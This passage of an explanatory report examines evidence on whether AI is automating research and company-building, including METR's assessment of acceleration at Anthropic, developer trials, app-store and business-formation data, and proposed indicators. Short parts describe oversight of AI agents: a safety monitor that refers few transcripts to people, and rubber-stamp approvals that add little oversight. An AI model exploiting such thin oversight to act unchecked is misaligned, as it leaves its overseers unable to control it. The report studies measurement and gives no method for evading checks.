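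An Anthropic employee described the same change as a loss. People used to ask each other for small favours, such as help with a script, and became a little more aware of one another each time. Claude is faster and leaves nobody owing a favour, but, in the employee's words, "each of these is a lost bid for human collaboration". In an earlier study of its engineers' use of 2025 models, Anthropic had already raised concerns about how staff would keep up their technical skills and learn from mentors.

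People have also moved toward checking, as the task model predicts. Anthropic's engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it, and the company has automated part of the review. Claude now reads every proposed change, and Anthropic estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot website. Human reviewers are still worth keeping because, by that estimate, Claude would have missed the other two-thirds.

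People still mostly choose what to try next, but Anthropic has tested how well Claude could do this. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked it for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was also shown how the session ended, compared Claude's choice with the researcher's. The best model's suggestion was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

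The researcher had chosen badly in these cases, so their choices were easy to beat. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, Claude's suggestion beat the researcher's choice only about 20% of the time. A researcher who always followed Claude's advice would therefore avoid some detours but give up many good decisions.

### Is AI research itself going faster?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing to an outside audit of whether this activity speeds up progress. From August to October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

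METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. The main evidence is an index that combines many test scores into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a statistical range of 1.5 to 2.8.

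Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the scores were analysed, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. METR also warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check.

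METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting people, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration.

Anthropic's earlier statements were more cautious. In August, it said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In September, it reported no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI in the system card (technical report) for Claude Opus 5.5. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the same card.

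METR's result is compatible with the September finding, because METR's factor of two includes acceleration from every cause, not just AI. Suppose Anthropic used to make one unit of progress a year and now makes two. If AI accounts for 80% of the additional unit, the company would make 1.2 units without AI, so AI multiplies its pace by about 1.7.

The August statement looks less candid. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher true value plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the document. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had in mid-July may plausibly have crossed its early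 warning threshold.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact unpublished information, and it removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, and he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

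The unreleased models are especially important because the public ones alone don't clearly show that progress has sped up. According to thezvi, someone looking only at public models could see one jump in early 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview was released, and otherwise an unchanged trend.

METR has some independence from Anthropic. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Its staff disagreed among themselves about parts of the evidence. The finding is still much more reliable than a company's own claim, but for now readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of following its reasoning.

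### What have independent tests found?

Anthropic's strongest example of automated research is an experiment from April 2026 in which a group of agents worked on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. However, people chose the problem and designed the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

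Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research without a ready-made score in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave the agents the questions behind two unpublished AI research papers, so the agents could not have read the answers during training. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote the two papers then judged the agents' results and rejected both.

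These are only two cases, and a researcher who has spent months on a question may judge a different answer harshly. The agents also used a model that Anthropic has since replaced with better ones. But the contrast with the safety experiment makes sense. Agents can try hundreds of variations when they can use a number to tell which is best, just as they can use Lean in mathematics, but in open-ended work they have to decide for themselves what counts as a good answer.

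The most careful test of AI in everyday programming is a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. When they could, most used a code editor with Claude models from early 2025.

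The tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI, with a statistical range from 2% to 39% longer. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They knew their projects extremely well, so the AI had little to add, and they spent time writing instructions and correcting its output.

That result is about early tools and is now historical, but it is still useful because it shows how badly skilled people misjudged their own speed, even on tasks they had just finished.

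METR began a follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who returned from the first trial now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster. Both confidence intervals included zero, so chance could explain either gain.

METR had trouble running the experiment because a growing number of developers did not want to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back certain tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. These were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so the trial likely underestimated AI's effect. METR decided it could no longer rely on this design.

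The refusals are evidence of a change in practice. METR offered to pay these developers for work they would have done anyway, and many still would not give up their agents. They clearly preferred to work with agents, even if they misjudged how much time AI saved them.

### Why is progress so much slower than the people?

The measures of how much work has changed differ widely from the measure of how much faster progress has become. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff with access to the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive.

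| Measure | Company and date | Figure | Who or what judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude | Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80% | Automatic count of lines |
| Merged code per engineer per day | Anthropic, spring 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 times | Automatic count |
| Own output with AI | Anthropic, March 2026 | 4 times | Staff |
| Own output with AI | Anthropic, October 2026 | About 12 times | Staff with the best internal model |
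| Research and development that Claude leads | Anthropic, August 2026 | 26% | Anthropic's models |
| Agent workdays per human workday | OpenAI, August 2026 | 3.1 | Running time |
| Pace of improvement on tests | Anthropic, October 2026 | About 2 times | METR |

Part of the gap must come from people overestimating their gains. METR called the October polls very weak evidence because staff answered them with little effort. The 2025 trial gives a rough idea of how large the error might be. Those developers thought they were working 1.25 times as fast as without AI but were working about 0.84 times as fast, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. The same error would reduce Anthropic's twelvefold gain to eightfold, still far above twofold.

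Staff may also count work that was worth much less than the time it would once have taken. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would never have spent that much of an engineer's time on those errors, so Claude did not save the company four years of work.

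The rest of the gap could come from waiting. Suppose an AI project takes 100 days, of which people work for 50 and wait for training runs for the other 50. If AI makes them 12 times as fast, their part shrinks to about four days, but the project still takes 54 days, so it finishes only 1.85 times as fast. In general, if people's work takes up a share *p* of the project and AI makes that work *s* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

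1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic uses it to explain its own bottlenecks. If *p* is one half, making people four times as fast makes the project 1.6 times as fast, and even an infinite gain in their speed would only double the project's. Researchers could therefore go from writing most of their code to writing none, and triple their own speed, while the company progressed only 1.5 times as fast as before.

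Some evidence from OpenAI suggests that computing power is scarce. In August 2026, the company restricted experiments with its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the computing power used for one type of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers did more of the same type of training on other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. They evidently had many other experiments that they had lacked the computing power to run.

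These explanations lead to different forecasts. If waiting is the main limit, Anthropic's pace may level off near its present rate however good its agents become. If staff are mostly overestimating their gains, better agents could still speed up the company a great deal. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months, which favours the second forecast. But it has little confidence in that conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

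For progress to keep accelerating, each generation of models must also speed up researchers by more than the work grows. Suppose one generation takes 12 months to develop, and each new generation requires 1.5 times as much work as the last. If each generation makes researchers 1.3 times as fast, the next one takes about 14 months and the one after that 16, so progress slows even as researchers speed up. If each generation makes them twice as fast, the next takes nine months and the one after that less than seven. The company could truthfully report in both cases that its researchers were working faster than ever, so that report alone would not show whether progress was accelerating.

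## Has AI changed how entrepreneurs start and build companies?

A founder can rent coding agents much like the ones OpenAI and Anthropic use, and a two-person company can release a product without waiting for thousands of chips. If AI is automating the work of building companies, we should expect new companies to employ fewer people and need less money before their first product. Founders should also be trying more products, because each attempt costs less, and entering technical fields in which they have no training. If AI also speeds up research, more founders should be building companies on new science.

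The best evidence comes from software, where programmers leave a dated record of almost every step from the first line of code to the finished product.

### Do developers who use AI release more software?

Programmers save their work in small bundles called commits. When a change is ready, they open a pull request to ask colleagues to check the code and merge it into the project. From time to time they publish a release, a numbered version that others can install.

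*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured each of these steps for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It compared autocomplete, which suggests code as a programmer types, with agents that work alongside the programmer and agents that work on a task alone. It matched each adopter with a developer who had been about equally active in the same week a year earlier. The table gives the difference 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

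| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside | Agents working alone | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | 1.3 times |

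Developers with all three tools would therefore make 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. The last column adds up effects from different groups of developers, since the autocomplete users started in 2022 and the agent users later. A "project" is any code repository the developer contributed to, so 50% more projects doesn't mean 50% more products.

Like the scientists who adopted LLMs, developers may adopt a tool just when they are about to get busy. To test this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison for two tools without AI. Activity jumped when developers subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid plan, but the increase soon vanished. Adopters of Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any machine, kept a 23% gain in commits. Docker may have caused some of that gain, but even if all 23% were bias from the timing of adoption, most of the 109% gain from agents would remain.

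The increase in releases is less certain than the increase in code. Adopters of Claude Code published 29% more releases, while adopters of OpenAI's Codex or GitHub's agent showed no measurable increase. Claude Code may be better at helping people finish projects, or it may attract more skilled programmers.

The least active quarter of developers had the largest percentage gain from working alongside agents. Their commits rose by 217%, compared with 62% for the most active quarter. That difference seems to fit the prediction that AI will let outsiders into technical fields, but the least active developers started from 0.4 commits a week, so they gained less than one, while the most active gained about 13. The study also covered only people who were already on GitHub, which excludes founders who had never written a program.

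### Where does the gain disappear?

Demirer and colleagues fitted a version of the task model to the autocomplete results, treating each step in the table as a mixture of what the previous step delivers and fresh human effort. The best fit had an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti chose for the whole economy, and gave the previous step a weight of 0.75. In the formula for combining tasks, an elasticity of 0.25 makes the exponent −3. If output at one step is *x* times what it was, output at the next step is

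(0.75·x^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times what it was. Autocomplete users changed 3.28 times as many lines of code. The formula predicts 1.54 times as many files, close to the 1.51 in the data. Applying it four more times predicts a 9% rise in releases, compared with the measured 10%.

If the number of lines grew without limit, the same calculation would give 59% more files and only 9.5% more releases. By this estimate, autocomplete already delivered nearly all the extra releases that faster code-writing alone could produce. Agents raised releases by 20%, which suggests they also help with later steps, such as organising changes and preparing pull requests. The model is simple, and with two fitted numbers it could match the five data points even if its explanation were wrong. But it explains how developers could write far more code and release only slightly more software.

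*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines one of the later steps, code review, at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief publicly set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company gave the researchers its records on 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

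AI doesn't account for all of that increase. He et al. compared each developer with colleagues in the same month and estimated the gain linked to AI at 1.46 times. Their estimates of the average gain over the whole period since each developer adopted AI range from 14% to 42%, depending on the method, and one of the lower estimates could be due to chance.

Developers don't seem to have gamed the target, as they could have by splitting one change into three. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features rose faster than pull requests as a whole. Developers did work slightly longer, but the extra days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

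He and colleagues originally called their result an "upper envelope", and in a later version of the paper an "upper bound", meaning that few companies should expect to do better. The company they studied was young, keen on AI and had many new projects, and it didn't limit what staff could spend on AI tools. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or roughly from under $2 to about $19 per pull request.

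The number of pull requests across the company tripled, but the number of people reviewing them rose by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many to check. The company responded by automating much of the checking. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. AI reviewers covered 84%, up from 19%.

Code quality did not visibly suffer. Developers undid merged changes no more often than before, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these short-term measures would miss undiscovered security holes and code that becomes harder to change each year.

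Open-source projects have also reduced human review, or at least recorded human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests that AI agents had written for popular projects and found that 61% had no recorded review. Someone may still have read the code without leaving a comment.

A start-up may gain more than this company did because all its code is new. He and colleagues found that AI adoption raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022 but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. A two-person company can also release code that nobody has read, which is harder for a bank. Managers, many of whom had written little code before, increased their pull requests by about 86%. This is modest evidence for the prediction about outsiders, since a founder who understands the product but rarely programs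 is in a similar position.

It is less clear how soon a new founder would benefit. At the company studied by He and colleagues, output rose by about 12% when a developer first adopted AI and had doubled after nine months. A beginner would need most of a year to catch up if the later gains came from practice, but would get them on her first day if they came from better models. The study couldn't separate the two explanations, because everyone was gaining experience while the models improved. Demirer and colleagues favour the explanation that the models got better. They found that output among people who had adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release levelled off for months, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5.

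### Where was the flood of shovelware?

In September 2025, software developer Mike Judge argued that AI coding tools could not be working as advertised. He had believed AI made him about 25% faster, until he read METR's trial in which experienced developers misjudged their own speed. He then timed his own work and found no clear benefit, though he had too few tasks for a statistically meaningful result.

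In *Where's the Shovelware?*, Judge (2025) looked beyond his own experience to counts of new software. Shovelware is low-quality software released in bulk. He reasoned that if millions of developers had become much more productive, there should be a surge of new apps, websites and games, including thousands of copies of Tetris. He found no such surge in the counts.

OSnews' *Vibecoding* took Judge's figures to mean that AI coding tools made nobody more productive. Searls (2025) objected in *I've got your shovelware right here* that many of those figures ended around March or April 2025, just when the tools had become good enough to matter.

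The argument has the same form as the claim that automation must be far off because laboratories haven't changed. For software, however, Demirer and colleagues have collected more than a year of later data from four places where people publish programs.

| Marketplace | New programs a month before | New programs a month in 2026 | New programs with almost no users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | About 100,000 | 79%, rising to 86% |
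| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025), after years of decline | About 60,000 | Small rise |
| Chrome Web Store | About 5,000 (2023) | About 13,000 | 18%, rising to 31% |
| SourceForge | Not given | Little change | Not measured |

"Almost no users" means fewer than ten ratings on the App Store, 100 downloads on Google Play or ten downloads on the Chrome store within three months. The rises in that column happened during 2025.

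The expected surge in new apps came, at least on Apple's App Store, within about a year of the end of Judge's data. The monthly count had stayed in the same range for two years and then at least doubled, which is a visible shift by any reasonable standard. AI may not be the only cause. The increase in Chrome extensions began in 2024, before most agents existed, and AI also gave developers something new to sell, because an app that passes questions to a chatbot takes little work to build.

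Existing developers probably didn't produce the whole increase. If everyone who used to publish on the App Store had released 30% more, the number of new apps a month would have risen from 40,000 to 52,000. This comparison is rough, because GitHub releases include updates to old programs and the tools have improved since many of the GitHub developers adopted them. Still, many of the apps beyond those 52,000 could come from people publishing for the first time, as the prediction about outsiders implies.

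Judge's conclusion could have been wrong even if new products had never surged. He inferred from the lack of new products that coding had not become faster, but autocomplete tripled the amount of code its users changed while raising their releases by only 10%. A 10% rise among some developers would be hard to see in a noisy monthly count. Counting scientists' discoveries could likewise miss a change in how they work.

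The lack of a flood was better evidence about the tools available in early 2025 than about later ones. Anyone who used it to predict 2026 implicitly assumed that the tools would not change.

Judge was right, though, to focus on what reaches other people rather than on developers' enthusiasm, and on that measure the sceptics still have a case. On all three stores where Demirer and colleagues could measure use, the new programs of 2025 were used no more in total than those of 2024. Ratings on the App Store and downloads on Google Play were roughly flat, while downloads of new Chrome extensions continued to fall fast.

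Demirer and colleagues' conclusion that the additional apps mostly fail to reach users is a little stronger than the figures support. Some of these apps may well be finding users, even though total use of new apps is flat. On the App Store, the share of new apps with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14% during 2025. A 50% increase in new apps over that period would have kept the number with at least ten ratings the same, and by April 2026 the monthly count of new apps had at least doubled.

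The flat total has two possible explanations, and the data can't distinguish between them. The new apps may be poor because testing and polishing still take human effort, in which case better agents would help. Or the apps may be as good as ever but compete for the attention of people who have no more time than before. Better agents would then make things harder for the typical founder, who can now build her app in a week but has to get it noticed among 100,000 others that month.

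### Are more people starting companies, and are they hiring?

Most companies don't make apps, but the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* (2026) cover the whole economy by counting applications for the tax number that identifies a business. There were 534,947 applications in September 2026, 4.7% more than the 510,794 listed for a year earlier in *Business Applications*, a series in FRED, the database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

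Business applications were already high before coding agents appeared. According to FRED, they came to 5.41 million in 2021, dipped and recovered twice, and reached 5.62 million in 2025. Growth has picked up recently. In FRED's monthly data, the average rose by a fifth between the first and last quarters of 2025, and from March to September 2026 it was about 530,000, or 13% above the 2025 average. Applications peaked at 578,926 in July but had fallen back by August, so a single month can mislead.

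If this continues, it may amount to a visible shift, but it would be hard to trace to AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, June 2026* (2026) list 97,096 applications that month in retail, 48,933 in construction and 12,999 in the information sector, which includes software publishing. Many software start-ups probably count as professional services, which had 82,990 applications, but that category also includes accountants and lawyers. An application also takes little effort and doesn't commit the applicant to starting a business. Someone who sells second-hand clothes online at weekends may file one without AI having played any part.

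Hiring figures are a more direct test of the prediction about smaller companies. In November 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau projected that 31,434 of that month's 535,041 business applications would lead to a business with employees within a year. In September 2026, with almost exactly the same number of applications, it projected 29,022, or 8% fewer. The number of applications that gave a planned date for first paying wages also fell, from 38,257 in November 2025 to 35,695 in June 2026, according to FRED's *Business Applications with Planned Wages*.

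The task model predicts this combination of more applications and fewer planned employees if AI does the work of a company's first hires. The same combination would also be expected if more people took up small sideline businesses, or if high interest rates made founders cautious about paying wages. The declines are small, cover less than a year and come from figures that the Census Bureau revises every autumn.

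A more serious weakness of the projections is that the Census Bureau uses a statistical model to estimate how many applicants will become employers, and in July 2026 it had records of actual first payrolls only up to the end of 2023. If a founder fills in the form exactly as a similar founder did in 2022, with the same industry and legal structure, but has an AI agent do the bookkeeping and never hires anyone, the model would still count her as a likely employer. At the present pace, complete figures on who hired within a year of applying in 2026 won't be available until about the end of 2029.

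The person in the worked example, who had reason to expect more change from founders than from scientists, therefore learns little so far. The available figures are weak evidence of smaller companies, and she should barely change her estimate until payroll records cover the recent period.

Tax applications don't record how many founders a company has, how much money it has raised or whether it is based on recent science. Even when it's clear whether a company has hired anyone, its team size is uncertain, because two founders without employees look the same in the data as one. Total venture funding is also a poor guide to how much capital a new product needs. Companies that train AI models raise enormous sums to pay for chips, which could increase the total even if a typical start-up needed less than before.

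The software studies allow a rough estimate of how AI changes the cost of building a product. Suppose a developer costs a start-up $150,000 a year. AI tools at the rate that He and colleagues observed in April 2026 would add about $10,000. If she publishes 30% more releases, the cost of each falls by about 18%. A founder who had to raise $1 million for a first product would still have to raise about $820,000. A founder who can avoid hiring the developer would save far more, so the missing data on first hires matter a great deal.

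### Does AI advice help people run a business?

Besides building a product, founders have to set prices, choose suppliers and decide what to try next, and a chatbot can advise them on all of this. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues report a randomised trial in Kenya that tested whether such advice helps. They gave some business owners an AI assistant based on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and compared their revenues and profits with those of owners who didn't get it. The 640 participants ran farms, restaurants, clothing shops and internet cafés, according to Columbia Business School.

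On average, the AI assistant made no detectable difference, but its effect differed between owners who had been doing well before the trial and those who hadn't. The weaker businesses did nearly 10% worse with AI advice than without it, while the stronger ones may have done over 15% better. If the two groups were the same size, the average effect would be a gain of about 2.5%, which could easily go undetected in a trial with 640 varied businesses.

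The gain for strong businesses is less certain than it often sounds. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, a summary for managers by Otis and colleagues (2026), reports a 15% boost without qualification, but the journal article says only that these owners may have benefited. The evidence is stronger for the gap between the groups, which was more than a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the businesses' results varied).

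Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they carried out different suggestions. According to the summary, the weaker owners followed generic or misleading advice because they lacked the judgement to filter it out. For example, the assistant might tell two restaurant owners to cut prices and advertise. An owner who knows that her regulars come for the cooking would ignore the advice to cut prices, while one who doesn't know this about his own might follow it and lose money on every meal.

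In this trial, the AI gave advice and the owners still did everything themselves. Most of them were running established local businesses, not building new technology companies. A newer model might give less misleading advice, and a software founder can often test a suggestion in a day and drop it if it fails, which a farmer can't do with a crop.

If founders are limited mainly by their judgement, as scientists may be, AI could make the best new companies much stronger and make some of the weaker ones fail faster. Neither effect would appear in the number of companies started each month.

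## Which indicators would tell automation from assistance?

The number of companies started each month is a very indirect measure of how founders spend their days. Records of the work itself would show a change sooner, but few organisations keep them.

A useful indicator must also move differently under automation than under assistance. Adoption rises under both, so it doesn't distinguish them. The nine indicators in the table meet this requirement at least in part, and those closest to the work come first.

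| Indicator | If AI assists | If AI automates | Data source | Delay | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time use | Same tasks, fewer hours on each | Almost no hours on some tasks, except for checking | Time-tracking software, work diaries | Weeks to a year | New priorities |
| Tasks finished without human help | People step in on most long tasks | People rarely step in, even on long tasks | Agents' activity logs | Weeks | Harder or easier tasks |
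| Spending on agents against salaries | Small next to salaries | Can approach or pass salaries | Company accounts, surveys of research spending | Months to two years | Price of computing |
| Hiring of assistants and juniors | Little change | Falls where agents do junior work | Payrolls, university surveys | A month to two years | Research funding |
| Team size | Slightly smaller, or unchanged | Fewer people for the same kind of project | Contribution statements, payrolls | One to three years | More ambitious projects |
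| Entry by outsiders | People move into neighbouring fields | People without training finish whole projects | Publication histories, app stores | Months to three years | Weak work that few people use |
| Verified results per researcher | Modest rise | Large rise where checking is cheap | Machine-checked proofs, repeated experiments | Months to years | Choice of easier problems |
| Time from idea to tested product | Slightly shorter | Shorter, until only waiting is left | Project records, trial registries | As long as the project | Simpler products |
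| Productivity growth | Rises by tenths of a point | Could rise by several points | National accounts | One year to several decades | Booms and recessions |

The last three rows measure whether research and production get faster. Large-scale assistance could also speed up both, so readers need the first two rows to identify the cause.

### Reading the closest indicators

The sign of automation is that people spend almost no time on a task while their group completes at least as much of it as before. An LLM that helps a postdoctoral researcher in a cell biology group might cut her data analysis from ten hours a week to seven. An agent that takes over the analysis might cut it to one hour, which she spends checking the results. Hours alone are not enough to identify automation, because hers would also fall if the group did less analysis.

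The share of tasks that agents finish without help can mislead when the mix of tasks changes. Suppose nine in ten tasks are short, and people step in on 20% of the short tasks and 60% of the long ones, or 24% overall. A better agent needs help with only 10% of short tasks and 40% of long ones, so researchers give it more long tasks, and these now make up seven in ten. People then step in on 31% of tasks, although the agent has improved at both kinds. A fair comparison would keep the difficulty of the tasks fixed.

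Average time from idea to tested product can mislead for a different reason. By 2028, the only finished projects that began in 2026 will be the quick ones, so their average length will look short whether or not AI speeds up the work. A better indicator would be the share of all projects begun in a given year that reached a test within two years.

### Computing budgets and junior hiring

If AI takes over research tasks, some of the money for salaries may move to computing. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest that AI companies track the capital share of their research spending:

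computing costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

A company that spends $1 billion on researchers and $3 billion on computing has a capital share of 75%. If it doubles its computing to train a bigger model, the share rises to 86%, even if nobody works differently. Chan and colleagues therefore also want companies to report what they use their computing for. If a larger share went to agents that work for the company's own staff, especially relative to the share used for customers, that would be a better sign of automation.

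One simple indicator is how much a company spends on agents compared with what it pays the people who use them. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code had reached about 7% of a $150,000 salary by April 2026. At customer prices, the median OpenAI researcher's agents cost about as much as another employee. The first figure looks like assistance, while the second is high enough to be compatible with automation. However, OpenAI pays less for computing than its customers do, so its staff can afford to leave agents running on work of little value.

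Low spending on agents is weak evidence against automation, because the cell biology group could hand all its analysis to agents and still spend most of its money on cultures and salaries. High spending on agents is stronger evidence for automation.

University budgets are harder to interpret. The US National Science Foundation's yearly survey of university research spending separates salaries from equipment and software, but the figures come out more than a year after the spending. A laboratory could also record its payments for agents under several headings.

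Research assistants, doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers do much of the coding, reading and routine analysis that agents can already do. If agents replaced them, hiring of research assistants should fall first because they often have short contracts. The total number of doctoral students would fall slowly because most are several years into their degrees, so new admissions would show the change sooner.

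Steady hiring wouldn't show that automation was far away. Chan and colleagues point out that people can become more valuable as AI takes over the tasks around them, so the number of researchers could stay high, or even rise, until AI can do the last tasks that need a person. A fall in hiring would be stronger evidence of automation, but only if research funding hadn't fallen too. Comparing bench and computational groups with the same funder could help separate automation from budget cuts. A budget cut should affect both similarly, whereas AI agents should mainly reduce hiring in the computational groups.

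The fastest source on junior jobs is probably the Canaries Dashboard in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). The lab and the research arm of ADP, a payroll company, update it monthly, and it tracks employment by age and exposure to AI. But it covers young workers in general, so changes in much larger occupations could hide a large fall in the hiring of laboratory assistants. For doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, yearly university surveys are slower but more relevant.

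### Proposals for measuring the automation of AI research

The capital share is one of 14 measures that Chan and colleagues propose for AI companies. Some come from experiments, such as ones that compare how well people, AI systems and mixed teams do the same research tasks. If mixed teams do best, people still add something. If AI alone does as well as mixed teams, a company could automate the task, although it may not have done so.

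Software could also classify what is on researchers' screens and record how much time they spend writing code, designing experiments, instructing agents and reviewing what agents produce. Chan and colleagues would regard a large shift toward the last two activities as strong evidence of automation. But the shift could also mean heavy assistance, since someone who corrects an agent every five minutes spends her day instructing and reviewing too. To distinguish the two, the records would also need to include how much work was produced per hour of supervision.

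Companies could also list what agents may do without a person's approval, such as changing important code or starting a training run. This list is easy to compile, but formal permission can differ from practice. If a person approves 300 changes a day without reading them, requiring approval adds little oversight.

Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) starts from a list of tasks. The standard US survey of occupations is too vague for this purpose. Its first task for computer research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could describe almost anything they do. Epoch AI instead split a task whenever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. It rated each task itself and calls the ratings "quite subjective". (Joe Kwon worked on both proposals, so they are not fully independent.)

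*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic applied Epoch AI's scale to its own work. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels, including 378 at the most detailed. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings.

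Sampling from real records is better than asking staff for one overall impression, but any share of tasks depends on what counts as a task. Suppose a team has 100 tasks and AI does ten of them. The team then adds 50 tests that took too much effort to run before AI agents, and AI runs them all. AI's share rises from 10% to 40%, although people still do the same 90 tasks. Tracking a fixed list of tasks would avoid this problem, but would leave out new work that matters. Epoch AI also warns that AI might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, and a list of human tasks wouldn't capture that progress.

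Anthropic has also published figures on how it supervises agents. According to Raj, about 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any given time in August. Its monitoring system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of them went to people. These figures measure how rarely the safety monitor referred work to a person, but not how often researchers corrected the agents' work, which would be a better indicator of automation.

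None of these proposals defines how much automation is too much. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic's measures have no thresholds that would trigger limits and don't test whether staff still understand the research. The data also depend on what companies choose to release. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, considers the existing evidence insufficient to measure automated AI research. Some governments now require AI companies to disclose more about their models, but CSET finds that these rules don't focus on automation. A company might exaggerate automation to impress investors or, as Chan and colleagues suggest, understate it to avoid regulation.

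### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for early signs in data on the whole economy. By a singularity he meant a point after which rapid progress in computing and AI makes the economy grow faster and faster. If one were approaching, he reasoned, several trends should already be visible. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) lists six:

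- Capital, such as machines and software, can easily replace labour (an elasticity of substitution above one).
- Productivity growth rises.
- Capital receives a growing share of income.
- The capital stock grows faster than output, perhaps at an increasing rate.
- Computers and software make up a growing share of capital.
- A growing part of productivity growth escapes official statistics.

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Davidson noted two slow trends toward it, one in the importance of capital and the other in the importance of information technology.

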